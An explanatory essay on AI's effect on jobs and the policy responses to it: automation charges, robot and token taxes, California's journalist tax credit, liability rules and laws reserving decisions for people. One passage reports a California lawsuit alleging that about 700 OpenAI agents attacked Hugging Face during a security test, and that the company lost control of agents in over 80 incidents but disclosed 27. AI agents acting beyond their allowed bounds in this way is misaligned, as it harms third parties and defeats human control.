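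Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the 40% of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed group is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them.

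Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused all this. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the differences began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller effect. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, so expensive borrowing is a less likely explanation.

France shows a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the Banque de France, found that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year. But fewer contracts also ended, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

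The Canadian evidence gives less reason to blame AI. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), a Statistics Canada study, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 whatever an occupation's exposure to AI. The study could not separate AI's effect from those of the pandemic, population change and the trade dispute with the United States. Statistics Canada later found little evidence that AI was to blame for the fall in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). The Bank of Canada did find that workers in exposed occupations face a higher risk of unemployment than before, mainly because unemployed people have more trouble finding work. But it measured that rise from 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released.

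In the model, a job never offered reduces spending as much as a layoff does, because a graduate without a wage has little to spend. The figures don't show a loss of wages large enough to reduce spending across the economy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that displacement has not reached the scale or speed their result needs, and they describe a weakness in the economy rather than a crisis already under way. In their model, lost spending hurts firms by lowering their selling prices. Genre and Parpais, who report a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms from early 2026, found that French firms expect AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years but don't expect their selling prices to fall significantly.

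A large fall in employment would not prove that firms had automated too much, because in the worked example workers lose jobs at the jointly best rate of 35% as well as at 65%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for falling profits alongside mass layoffs, since cost-cutting technology normally raises profits. Finding both would be striking evidence, but not finding them would prove little, because the seven firms in the example still earn slightly more than before they automated. Their profits would fall below the starting level only if each automated task reduced spending in the sector by more than about 0.38, compared with the 0.35 assumed. A better test would compare how much each firm automates with what happens to its rivals' sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose looking at banks, among other places, because regulators make banks report enough to show both.

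## Taxes, subsidies and liability

A government that wanted banks to automate less could put a price on automation instead of choosing which banking jobs to protect. Each bank would then decide which tasks are still worth automating, since its managers know far more about the work than officials do.

Putting a price on automation works best where the harm can be measured in money. Charging courts a fee to sentence people with software would not satisfy someone who believes that only a person may send another person to prison.

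### Setting the charge

In the model of competing firms, each automated task costs the sector ℓ in lost sales, but the firm that automates it bears only ℓ/N. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas set the corrective charge equal to the part that falls on rivals:

charge = ℓ − ℓ/N = ℓ(1 − 1/N)

In the seven-firm example, ℓ is 0.35, so the charge is 0.35 × 6/7 = 0.30. Subtracting the charge and a firm's own lost sales of 0.05 from its saving of 0.70 leaves 0.35. Each firm automates until the rising cost of integration reaches that amount, at 35% of tasks, which is the share the seven firms would choose together.

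The formula for the charge doesn't include the price of AI. If AI became free, the saving would rise to 1, and the same charge would limit the firms to automating 65% of tasks instead of 95%. The firms would also choose 65% if they decided jointly, so the charge would still be correct even though people had lost most of the tasks. The charge corrects for lost sales and doesn't preserve any particular number of jobs.

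The rate doesn't have to be exact. The firms' loss from over-automation grows with the square of the gap between how much they automate and how much they would jointly choose to, so a charge of 0.15, half the right size, removes three-quarters of the loss. A charge of 0.60, twice the right size, would cut automation to 5% and cause as much loss as no charge.

The effect of the charge on firms would depend on how the revenue was spent. A firm that paid a charge of 0.30 on 35% of tasks would lose 0.105 per task but gain only 0.061 by automating, leaving it worse off than if nobody had automated. Returning the revenue to firms in equal payments, regardless of how much each one automates, would fix that. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think it more natural to spend the revenue on displaced workers. If retraining raised the share of lost wages that workers recover from 30% to 60%, the necessary charge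 would fall to 0.17, and firms would gain 0.039 per task after paying it, compared with 0.016 with no charge. But retraining takes years, and firms would start paying immediately.

### What counts as an automated task

A tax on automation is hard to apply when AI eliminates a job without fully taking over any task. For example, five clerks might start drafting letters with AI, and a year later the firm might need only four. The Institute of Economic Affairs' *Robot tax would damage UK investment* raises a similar difficulty about physical robots, which is how to define a robot and decide which ones to tax. The institute opposes such taxes, but the difficulty is real, and software makes it worse.

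Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas answer that a tax authority can demand payroll and purchasing records that rival firms never see. Those records would show one fewer clerk and a new software bill, but not whether the software replaced the clerk or the firm lost business. A tax on layoffs would count dismissals, so the authority wouldn't need to establish their cause. But it would also fall on firms shrinking for other reasons, and it would miss firms that cut jobs by hiring fewer young people.

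The tax is even harder to apply to a firm that never employed anyone. If it covers only tasks moved from a person to a machine, a start-up that has used machines from its first day owes nothing. In the example, an established firm would pay 0.30 for the AI and another 0.30 in tax on each automated task, while the start-up would pay only for the AI. The start-up could then undercut the older firm and take its customers, and the older firm's workers would lose their jobs anyway. Taxing all use of AI would reach the start-up, but it would also tax a nurse who uses AI to check a dose.

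Taxing automation could also discourage useful investment. ITIF's *The Case Against Taxing Robots* (2019) argues that an ageing country with slow productivity growth needs more machinery, and that a tax would hold back the growth that raises wages. This is a good argument against a high tax on every machine, but a weaker one against a tax that offsets an existing bias towards machines. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) points out that about three-quarters of US federal revenue comes from taxes on labour, while the law taxes capital more lightly and lets firms write off equipment early. The tax system therefore already favours the computer when an employer compares the cost of a computer with that of a clerk.

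Finally, firms can avoid the tax by moving the work abroad. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest either coordinating the tax between countries or charging imports, as some governments do for carbon. An import charge would be harder to apply to a legal memo than to steel, because customs officers can't tell how much of the memo a machine wrote.

### How high, and for how long

Economists usually advise against taxing the things firms use in production, because such taxes reduce output and a government can normally do better by taxing incomes instead. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) finds a temporary exception. In its model, robots replace people in routine jobs and make people in other jobs more productive. The government can see what people earn but not what kind of worker they are, so if it helps low earners generously, some highly paid workers will cut their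 hours to collect the help too. A robot tax narrows the wage gap, which makes cutting hours less tempting and lets the government do more for routine workers.

The best tax rate in their calculations is 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next, 0.6% in the one after that, and then zero. They put the effective rate under existing American law at 1.8%. The tax ends because workers in the model choose an occupation before they start work and can't change it. It helps those already in routine jobs when robots become cheap, until they retire. Younger people can anticipate this change and train for other work, and a permanent tax would give them less reason to do so.

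Rebelo and colleagues admit that every later government would be tempted to extend the tax to help whoever was then in routine work. A larger problem in 2026 is that the model depends on young people being able to train for non-routine jobs. If AI can do much of a programmer's or a lawyer's work, students can't easily tell which occupations are safe, and the case for ending the tax on schedule is weaker.

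Costinot and Werning, in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, start from measured effects on wages and make fewer assumptions about how production works. They arrive at a tax of 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value, according to Dizikes (2022), in *Should we tax robots?*. They also find that the right tax may fall as automation spreads, even while inequality grows, because each additional robot may widen the wage gap less. Werning said that people who want a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off". The tax estimates are based partly on a study of American industrial robots between 1990 and 2007, and nobody knows whether AI in offices affects wages in the same way.

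These rates are far smaller than the charge in the seven-firm example, which doubles the price of AI. In that example, a 5.1% tax would reduce automation only from 65% of tasks to 63.5%. The taxes in the two studies are meant to reduce inequality, whereas Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's charge is meant to recover lost sales. If falling interest rates would restore spending, as they might outside a slump, there is no case for the larger charge, and the low single-digit tax rates are the better guide.

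### Bills in Congress

Of Ramzanali's 34 taxes, only four are automation taxes that employers would pay: a robot tax, equal taxation of labour and capital, a layoff tax and a surcharge for displaced workers. Members of Congress have mostly proposed other kinds. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) describes plans that range from taxing AI tokens to an excise tax on the energy that data centres use. (Tokens are the fragments of text by which AI companies meter their services.)

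In August 2026 Representative Greg Casar and two other Democrats introduced a bill to protect workers from mass unemployment caused by AI (Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). An excise tax on AI tokens would pay for jobs in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). Senator Mark Kelly followed in September with a bill to tax AI and digital advertising at the largest technology companies. The money would go to worker programmes and higher unemployment benefits (Bramwell, *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly’s Labor-Focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*, 2026).

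Taxes on tokens and energy are mainly ways to raise money. A token tax makes AI more expensive to use and reaches firms that never had staff, but a call centre that dismissed all its agents would pay the same per token as a doctor looking up a rare disease. A company that ran an open-weight model on its own machines would have no bill for the government to tax. An energy tax would be easier to collect, since utilities already meter electricity, but it would also fall on other uses of data centres, such as storing photographs and streaming films.

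Countries have long debated robot taxes but have done little to introduce them. Dizikes reports that South Korea reduced its incentives for firms to install robots, which is a subsidy cut rather than a tax, and that European Union policymakers considered a robot tax but didn't enact one.

### Paying to keep reporters

A government can create the same incentive by paying firms to keep workers. California will do this for local journalism from 2027 through 2031. The California Franchise Tax Board's *Local News Outlet Refundable Tax Credit* lists a credit of $20,000 a year for each of an outlet's first five full-time journalists and $15,000 for each one after that. The outlet also gets $7,500 for each part-time journalist and an extra $15,000 for each newly created full-time post. Because the credit is refundable, an outlet that owes no tax receives the money in cash. To count as full-time,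 a journalist must work at least 30 hours a week for more than half the year and be paid at an annual rate of at least $35,000. To claim the main credit for a journalist, the outlet must also have employed that person full-time the year before.

Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, counts the credit as an AI labour law. He quotes Matt Pearce of Rebuild Local News, the group that sponsored it, as saying it "literally changes the math of automation". For example, if a publisher replaced a reporter who costs $65,000 a year with software and some extra editing, it might spend less to fill her pages, but it would lose the credit it receives for employing her.

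| Yearly cost of the replacement | Saving with no credit | Saving if the outlet has eight reporters | Saving if it has five |
|---|---|---|---|
| $53,000 | $12,000 | −$3,000 | −$8,000 |
| $48,000 | $17,000 | $2,000 | −$3,000 |
| $40,000 | $25,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 |

The credit saves the reporter's job only where AI costs slightly less than she does. If software could do her whole job for $5,000, neither a $15,000 nor a $20,000 credit would keep her employed. The credit is more likely to matter for work that still needs a person to attend council meetings and phone people afterwards. It also helps the lowest-paid reporters most, since $20,000 covers more than half of a $35,000 salary.

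Losing a $15,000 credit for employing a reporter costs a publisher the same as paying a $15,000 automation tax. The credit is much easier for the state to run, because payroll records show whether the reporter is still employed and nobody has to define an automated task. A new site that publishes machine-written news and has never employed reporters gets no credit, so it has no tax advantage over a newspaper that employs them.

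The disadvantage is that the state also pays for reporters whom nobody was going to replace. The board counts about 2,600 journalists at some 600 local outlets and expects the credit to cost $40 million in 2027. If the credit saved one in ten of these jobs, each saved job would cost about $154,000 a year. California funds the credit by limiting companies' deductions for very high salaries, which should raise $57 million in 2027. The California Department of Finance's *Bill Analysis* (2026) still opposed the June version of the bill. The official measures of success will be the number of outlets that claim the credit and the amounts they receive, which do not show how many reporters would have lost their jobs without it.

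The credit also subsidizes employment regardless of how the employee uses AI. A publisher receives the same $20,000 for a reporter who lets software write all her stories as for one who writes them herself.

### Liability as a price on harm

Taxes and subsidies apply whether or not anybody gets hurt. Liability makes a firm pay afterwards, when its machine injures someone, and a sensible firm allows for that beforehand. It compares what it would save by using the machine with

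probability of harm × damages × chance that a court makes it pay

Under *negligence*, a firm owes damages for harm it caused only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under *strict liability* it owes them however careful it was.

Suppose a pharmacy could use software instead of a pharmacist to check prescriptions and save $2 on each. The software lets through a serious error once in 100,000 prescriptions, and each error does $500,000 of harm, an average of $5 per prescription. A second automated check would cost $1 per prescription and cut the errors to one in 250,000, reducing the average harm to $2 per prescription. Assume at first that the pharmacist makes no serious errors and that every victim with a valid claim wins.

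Reasonable care would include the second check, because it costs $1 and prevents $3 of harm. Under negligence, the pharmacy pays for the check, owes nothing when an error still gets through, and comes out $1 ahead by automating. Under strict liability, it would pay $1 for the check and $2 in damages to save $2, so it keeps the pharmacist. Both rules give the pharmacy a reason to automate carefully, but only strict liability also makes it consider whether automating is worthwhile at all. Here it isn't, because the total cost to everyone is $3 and the saving is $2.

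That result depends on victims being able to collect damages. If only 40% of them sued and won, the pharmacy would expect to pay 80 cents in damages instead of $2, and would automate even under strict liability. People often can't tell that software caused their injury, or can't afford to prove it, so the chance of having to pay may be well below 100%.

Insurance turns this uncertain bill into a regular premium. Since January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. A chain that fills millions of prescriptions could bear the risk itself, because its losses would average about $2 per prescription. A single shop could lose everything to one claim, so an exclusion might persuade a cautious owner to keep the pharmacist. It would do little to deter an owner with few assets, because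 a shop with $50,000 can't pay a $500,000 claim, so its expected bill is at most 20 cents per prescription.

### When liability favours the machine

Real pharmacists make mistakes. If those mistakes cause $4 of harm per prescription, strict liability gives the pharmacy a reason to replace its pharmacists. Keeping the pharmacist now costs it $4 in damages, while the software with its second check costs $3 and saves $2 in pay. The pharmacy gains $3 by automating, and patients are safer. Judging by Waymo's crash record, a taxi company that had to pay for every injury its cars caused would also have one more reason to stop employing drivers.

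Negligence law can let a firm reduce its legal bills by automating, even if it injures just as many people. An employer generally has to pay when an employee's carelessness injures someone. If software makes the same mistake, the victim may have to show that the firm itself was careless in choosing or supervising the software, which is harder.

Failing to use a machine can become negligent. In 1932 an American appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, although few tug operators supplied them at the time. A patient whose doctor missed a tumour could one day argue that a careful hospital would have had software read the scan. The hospital could meet that standard by using the software and still let a doctor make the diagnosis. But if the doctor overruled the software and was wrong, the hospital would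 have to justify that decision, so its lawyers might prefer that doctors stop overruling the software.

### The cases against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its head, Sam Altman, in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT. The complaint pleads both negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The state could therefore win on strict liability even if OpenAI proved that it had been careful. Florida wants damages and up to $10,000 for each violation of its consumer law.

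California sued OpenAI on November 16 over a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The state says about 700 OpenAI agents attacked the platform for roughly two and a half days during a security test (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*). It alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents but publicly disclosed only 27. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replies that the state is singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

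California could bring its case against OpenAI without waiting for a customer to be injured. It argues that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance, meaning they interfere with rights the whole community shares, and that the company misled people about safety in breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law. Hugging Face says the intruders reached five customer datasets, so ordinary damages might have been small compared with the danger the state describes.

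The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, as happened to Hugging Face. The clause would have a much stronger effect if developers couldn't avoid liability by showing that they had taken reasonable care, for the same reason that strict liability kept the pharmacist in her job.

California's suit seeks a low fixed penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, but it could count violations in other ways and reach a far larger sum. The state also demands the profits from the practices, which could cost much more than the fixed penalty, and a court order to stop the practices. OpenAI couldn't treat such an order as a cost of doing business.

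## Laws that reserve tasks for people

A legislature can order every school, clinic or employer in a state to stop a practice before anyone is harmed, while a court can give that order to one company.

The protection such a law offers depends largely on its verb. For example, a legislature that wants people, not software, to decide whether to take a child from her parents could word the rule in several ways.

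| Wording | What the agency could still do |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers must be human | Employ a caseworker who files whatever the software decides |
| Nobody may rely solely on software | Follow the software, provided something else also counts |
| A person must make the decision | Have software recommend an outcome in every case |
| Software may not advise on the decision | Use software for transcripts, scheduling and records |
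| Nobody may use software in these cases | Do everything by hand |

The other clauses determine whether the verb has any effect. A duty that binds only employers does not cover a platform whose drivers are contractors. People can't complain if they never learn that software was used to judge them. If only a busy agency can enforce the rule, it may ignore complaints. A review date requires the legislature to reconsider the rule after the technology has changed.

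California's laws of 2026 use several of these wordings. Reports give different dates for when Governor Gavin Newsom signed them, partly because some trackers list the date of the last vote. The summary in GovBuddy's *SB 928* (2026) gives August 13 for the law on California State University (Cal State) faculty, the day the Assembly passed it 74 to 0. The official text on the same page shows that Newsom signed it on August 27.

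| Law | Signed | Binds | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2148 | June 30 | Public schools | Employees and contractors must be natural persons |
| SB 928 | August 27 | Cal State | Faculty, and each course's instructor of record, must be qualified persons |
| SB 947 | September 30 | Employers | No discipline or dismissal by software alone |
| AB 1979 | September 30 | Hospitals, clinics, doctors' offices | Clinicians must be able to use their own judgment |
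| Law on legal practice | Announced September 30 | Lawyers | No handing core legal work over fully to AI |
| Law on public comment | Announced September 30 | Local government meetings | Comments must come from real people |

### Reserving a post

AB 2148, the schools law, consists only of a definition. In the text that GovBuddy reproduces, a public school employee and a contractor performing services in a public school both "mean a natural person". The law has no penalty, notice requirement, enforcement agency or review date of its own.

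AB 2148 would not prevent a school from teaching mathematics to sixty pupils through an AI tutor with one adult in the room, because the tutor would be a product the school had bought, not an employee. Rules on class sizes and teaching credentials might prevent this. A school that replaced four of its ten mathematics teachers with software would also comply with AB 2148, because the remaining six would all be human.

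The word "contractor" creates a different problem because a company is a legal person but not a natural one. A literal reading would shut out every incorporated caterer and bus operator. Courts would probably avoid that by applying the word to the individuals a company sends, but it would then be unclear whether a company that sends nobody because it supplies tutoring entirely by software counts as a contractor.

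The bill was originally much broader. EdSource's *California law ensures humans, not AI, are teaching K-12 students* (2026) reports that an early version would have stopped schools and colleges from requiring staff to use educational technology, or from relying on AI-generated information in employment decisions. Legislators cut those clauses because of concerns about how schools would carry them out, and the Senate then passed the bill with no votes against it. When SB 947 takes effect, it will give teachers some of the protections that were cut, because it covers school districts.

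SB 928 comes closer to reserving a task. It requires every Cal State course to have a human instructor of record who meets the university's hiring rules, so a person is responsible for each course. The law doesn't limit how many courses one instructor can take on, or require that instructor to do the teaching. It also covers librarians, counselors and coaches, and expressly lets staff use AI to help students. According to Senator Sabrina Cervantes' *Cervantes’ Bill to Prevent California State University Faculty from Being Replaced*, Newsom had already signed two of her similar bills for community colleges, from 2024 and 2025.

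KALW's *New bill would halt AI from replacing Cal State professors* (2026) found few examples of the university trying to replace faculty with AI, though the university had signed and renewed a $17 million contract with OpenAI. A limit is easiest to pass at this stage, before students or suppliers depend on what it forbids. The unanimous votes for the bill are therefore weak evidence that legislators would keep the rule if AI could teach a course well for a tenth of the price.

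The rule on public comment reserves a right rather than a job. A resident who reads out a speech written by an AI system would seem to comply, since the comment still comes from her, but a property company that sent a thousand artificial residents to a planning hearing would not. A bill introduced in February proposed similar definitions of "person" and "member of the public" for state laws on open meetings, public records and environmental review (BillTrack50, 2026).

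### Reserving the decision to dismiss

SB 947 regulates a decision, regardless of who holds the post. Suppose a warehouse's software ranks a worker as the slowest on her shift and recommends dismissing her. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), her employer may not rely solely on that recommendation from July 1, 2027. If the employer relies primarily on it, a human must corroborate the decision, using either the data behind the recommendation or other evidence, such as a supervisor's evaluation. If that person can't corroborate the recommendation, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

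When the employer tells the worker she is dismissed, it must also give her a separate written notice. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on software and that a human corroborated the result, and it must name someone she can contact. She can then ask for a meaningful description of her data that the software used.

Allowing the reviewer to use the same data is a weakness. If the warehouse's scanners missed half the worker's parcels, the records would confirm the software's ranking and both would be wrong. Even a reviewer with better evidence may simply approve what the software recommends.

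The law also lets employers automate the worker's job. A warehouse can dismiss its whole picking team because robots now do the work, as long as a manager makes the decision. According to the Governor of California, another of the new laws requires employers to disclose when AI causes a mass layoff, but it doesn't prevent the layoff.

Newsom had vetoed an earlier version, SB 7, in 2025. A comparison with the text in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025) shows how much changed.

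| | SB 7, vetoed | SB 947, signed |
|---|---|---|
| Workers covered | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Notice before use | 30 days for staff, plus notice to job applicants | None |
| Register of systems | Employer must keep one | None |
| Human's duty | Review the output and any other relevant information | Corroborate the decision, or the employer can't use the output |
| Worker's access to data | A copy of the last 12 months | A description |
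| Customer ratings | May not be the only or main input | No rule |
| Labor Commissioner | Must enforce | May enforce |
| Proof of compliance | No special rule | Falls on the employer in some cases |

In his veto message, Newsom objected to SB 7's "unfocused notification requirements", which would apply to businesses using "even the most innocuous tools", according to the National Law Review. His objection was fair, because the bill required notice for any decision that materially affected a worker's hours or tasks, and so would have covered ordinary scheduling software. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes SB 947 as a response to his objections. The new bill drops the requirement to notify workers before a tool is used but keeps the requirement to notify them after a dismissal, when they have the most reason to want notice.

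The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators cut the bill further during 2026. An early version let workers sue for damages, but the final law leaves enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. The bill also originally covered "deactivation", the closing of a driver's account by a platform. Legislators removed that word and narrowed "worker" to "employee", which excluded many of the people whom software manages most closely.

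A smaller change may matter to unions. SB 7 would have barred employers from using software to "identify, profile, predict, or take adverse action against" workers for exercising their legal rights. SB 947 bars them only from using it to "predict and take adverse action". An employer that used software to predict who would join a union, but didn't act on the prediction, would have violated SB 7 but could argue that it complies with SB 947.

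SB 947 requires more of the reviewer than SB 7, under which a manager could have looked at the evidence, found nothing to support the software and dismissed the worker anyway. SB 947 also makes the employer prove its compliance once someone shows that the employer used software for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision". That phrase contains the word that legislators meant to remove and omits termination, so an employer defending a dismissal will probably argue that the burden of proof doesn't shift. Someone will have to litigate the question, and a court may treat the wording as a drafting mistake.

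The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a careful review takes a manager five hours at $80 an hour, it costs $400. An employer that skips the review with a one-in-ten chance of getting caught faces an expected penalty of $50. The law also allows punitive damages and legal fees, which are a much better deterrent, but only if the commissioner or a prosecutor has the staff to bring cases.

Besides the redrafting, union pressure may have influenced Newsom's decision to sign. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that union leaders had told Newsom that his decisions on nine AI bills, seven of which he signed, would affect their support for any presidential campaign he ran.

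### Doctors, nurses and lawyers

The two bills the governor vetoed would have protected health workers. AB 1979, the health bill he signed, had changed a great deal since the spring. The March version, described in the Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979* (2026), barred hospitals and clinics from using AI for any activity that required a licensed professional's judgment. By April, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), the bill only prohibited basing clinical decisions solely on a system's output and required a professional to exercise independent judgment before approving them. The July version, according to the board, required clinics only to take "reasonable steps" so that professionals could still exercise that judgment.

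The March version, for example, would probably have stopped a radiologist from using software that marks suspicious spots on a scan. The April version allowed her to use it but required her to form her own view. The July version required the hospital to leave her free to disagree with the software, but did not require it to ensure that she looked at the scan carefully enough to do so.

AB 1979 kept a useful clause that, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), bars clinics from using AI to direct unlicensed staff in work that requires a licence. Without it, a clinic could replace a nurse with a cheaper assistant who followed instructions from a tablet. The patient would still see a person, but nobody with a nurse's training would be making the judgments.

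One of the vetoed bills, AB 2575, would have let workers who care for patients override clinical software. It would also have barred hospitals from punishing them for doing so, even when a patient was harmed, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. The association opposed the bill, and its objection has some merit, since a nurse might carelessly dismiss a correct warning about a dose. But a nurse who expects punishment for every override that goes badly will learn to follow the software. Legislators could have limited the protection to overrides made in good faith and with written reasons.

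The rule for lawyers forbids them to hand core work over "fully", so they must remain responsible for a brief but can leave most of the drafting to AI. The rule is separate from AB 1651, an act on AI and the State Bar. *Governor Newsom signs legislation 8.22.2026* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the signing of that act five weeks earlier.

### Europe's right and Europe's bans

California borrowed the idea behind "solely" from older European law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It covers lenders, insurers and public agencies as well as employers. A company can automate the decision if that is necessary for a contract or the person explicitly consents, but it must then let the person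 give their side, contest the result and have a human intervene. A national or EU law can also authorise automation if it includes suitable safeguards.

The right belongs to the person affected, so someone who prefers a quick automated answer on a loan can agree to one. This suits cases where some people care about having a human decide and others don't. It works less well for people who have little choice, such as a job applicant who consents because refusing would end her application.

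In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed one way around Article 22. Schufa, a German credit agency, had argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. Companies that breach Article 22 risk fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, far more than California's $500.

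Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since May 2018. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to loosen it by allowing solely automated decisions under a contract even where a human could have made them. Britain had already relaxed its version in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows most solely automated decisions with safeguards and keeps the tighter limits mainly for sensitive data.

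The EU AI Act instead prohibits certain uses of AI outright. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, binds both the companies that sell such systems and the organisations that use them. The original list has eight practices, including social scoring and the untargeted collection of facial images to build recognition databases. Most of these are practices that nobody wants people to carry out either.

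Two of the eight bans do reserve a judgment for people. One forbids employers and schools from using AI to infer emotions from people's faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. A teacher can still notice that a pupil is upset, but having her approve the software's reading wouldn't make the software lawful. The other ban forbids using AI to predict that someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits, though police may use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts. The word "solely" again leads to arguments about how much a human must contribute.

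Fines for violating Article 5 of the EU AI Act can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover. The Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the list of prohibited practices. The prohibitions stay in force during that review, even if it is delayed.

### Therapists and drivers

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but needs the client's written consent before using it on a recorded or transcribed session. AI may draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it, but it may not communicate with clients therapeutically, make independent therapeutic decisions or detect emotions. The state's licensing department can fine violators up to $10,000 for each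 breach.

The Illinois law reserves far more than AB 2148 does. It bars clinics from offering clients an AI therapist for any length of time, whereas AB 2148 lets California schools have pupils use an AI tutor for hours. Whether the Illinois law applies depends on how a company describes its product. The law exempts self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy, and people can still describe their troubles to a general chatbot that isn't advertised as a therapist. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that Ash, a mental health app, was urging its Illinois users to write to their legislators, arguing that the state had banned apps like Ash and left the riskier general chatbots alone.

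Rules on drivers more often require a human only for a stage of testing. In California, a company needs separate state permits to test a self-driving car with a safety driver, to test one without a driver, and to offer the cars to the public. The state can also suspend these permits. In October 2023 it suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco.

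California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 to require a human safety operator in self-driving trucks of more than 10,000 pounds, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. The 2023 bill would have made the requirement provisional. After several years of testing, state officials would have had to report on safety and jobs and recommend whether to keep the operator.

Germany's law on autonomous driving, in force since 2021, allows driverless cars in approved areas but requires a human "technical supervisor" who can switch a car off remotely or approve a manoeuvre. The task reserved for people is therefore supervision rather than driving, and one person can supervise several cars.

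### Vague words and protected jobs

Opponents of these laws object that nobody can tell what they require. SB 947 doesn't define "primarily", so a manager who gives a software score 40% of the weight in a dismissal can't know whether she needs a formal review. Specifying conduct would work better than setting a numerical threshold, because managers don't weigh evidence in percentages and employers would record a figure just below it. The law could require the reviewer to see evidence the software didn't use, record what she concluded and have the authority to reverse the decision. The employer could then check its compliance without deciding what "primarily" means.

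A second complaint is that these laws protect the people who already have the jobs. Unions or professional bodies backed many of them. The California Faculty Association co-sponsored SB 928, and the California Nurses Association sponsored AB 1979. This backing is a reason to ask what each clause does for patients, but it doesn't make the laws wrong, since nurses are well placed to know when software gives bad advice. The ban on directing unlicensed staff clearly helps patients. A rule that stopped software from transcribing a nurse's notes would not, because it would leave the nurse less time for patients.

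How much these laws harm the public also depends on whether enough people are available to do the work. Reserving a post for a person does little harm at a university with more applicants than jobs. In a county with a six-month wait for a therapist, reserving therapy for people may leave some residents without any. A legislature could limit the harm by allowing supervised AI services wherever the wait for a licensed professional exceeds, for example, eight weeks.

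### When a limit should end

A ban can also outlast the weakness that justified it. Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot, in a randomised trial with 210 adults. Symptoms among users with depression fell by about half on average, a much larger drop than in the control group, which was on a waiting list. Because of that comparison, the trial doesn't show that the chatbot matches a human therapist. But Illinois's law has no clause that would lift the ban even if a later trial did show this.

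Under a *performance trigger*, the law would name a standard, and the limit would end, either altogether or for a particular system, when an independent body certified that the system met it. Which standard the law names can matter more than whether it includes a trigger. Suppose a city required a safety driver until a company could show, with 95% confidence, that its cars had fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Even if its cars had no serious crashes, the number of miles they would need to drive is about three divided by the human crash rate per mile. At the rate Waymo uses for crashes causing serious injury or death, 21 per 100 million miles, that is about 14 million miles. If the city counted only fatal crashes, at 2.2 per 100 million miles, the company would need about 136 million. A small company might never drive that far, so the standard that sounds stricter could leave the market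 to the company with the largest fleet.

Companies can also game triggers. A company could test its cars on quiet roads or its AI therapist on mild cases, so the certifying body has to choose the test conditions. The law should also let officials restore the limit if results get worse, as California did with Cruise.

Triggers of this kind don't suit laws based on an objection of principle, but the legislature can still set a *sunset clause*, which ends the law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. AB 2148, SB 928 and SB 947 have no such clause, although California's tax credit for employing journalists expires after 2031. In New Jersey, a single legislative leader can keep the ban on self-service petrol in place by refusing to hold a vote. If the ban had expired every ten years, its supporters would have had to win a vote each time to renew it.

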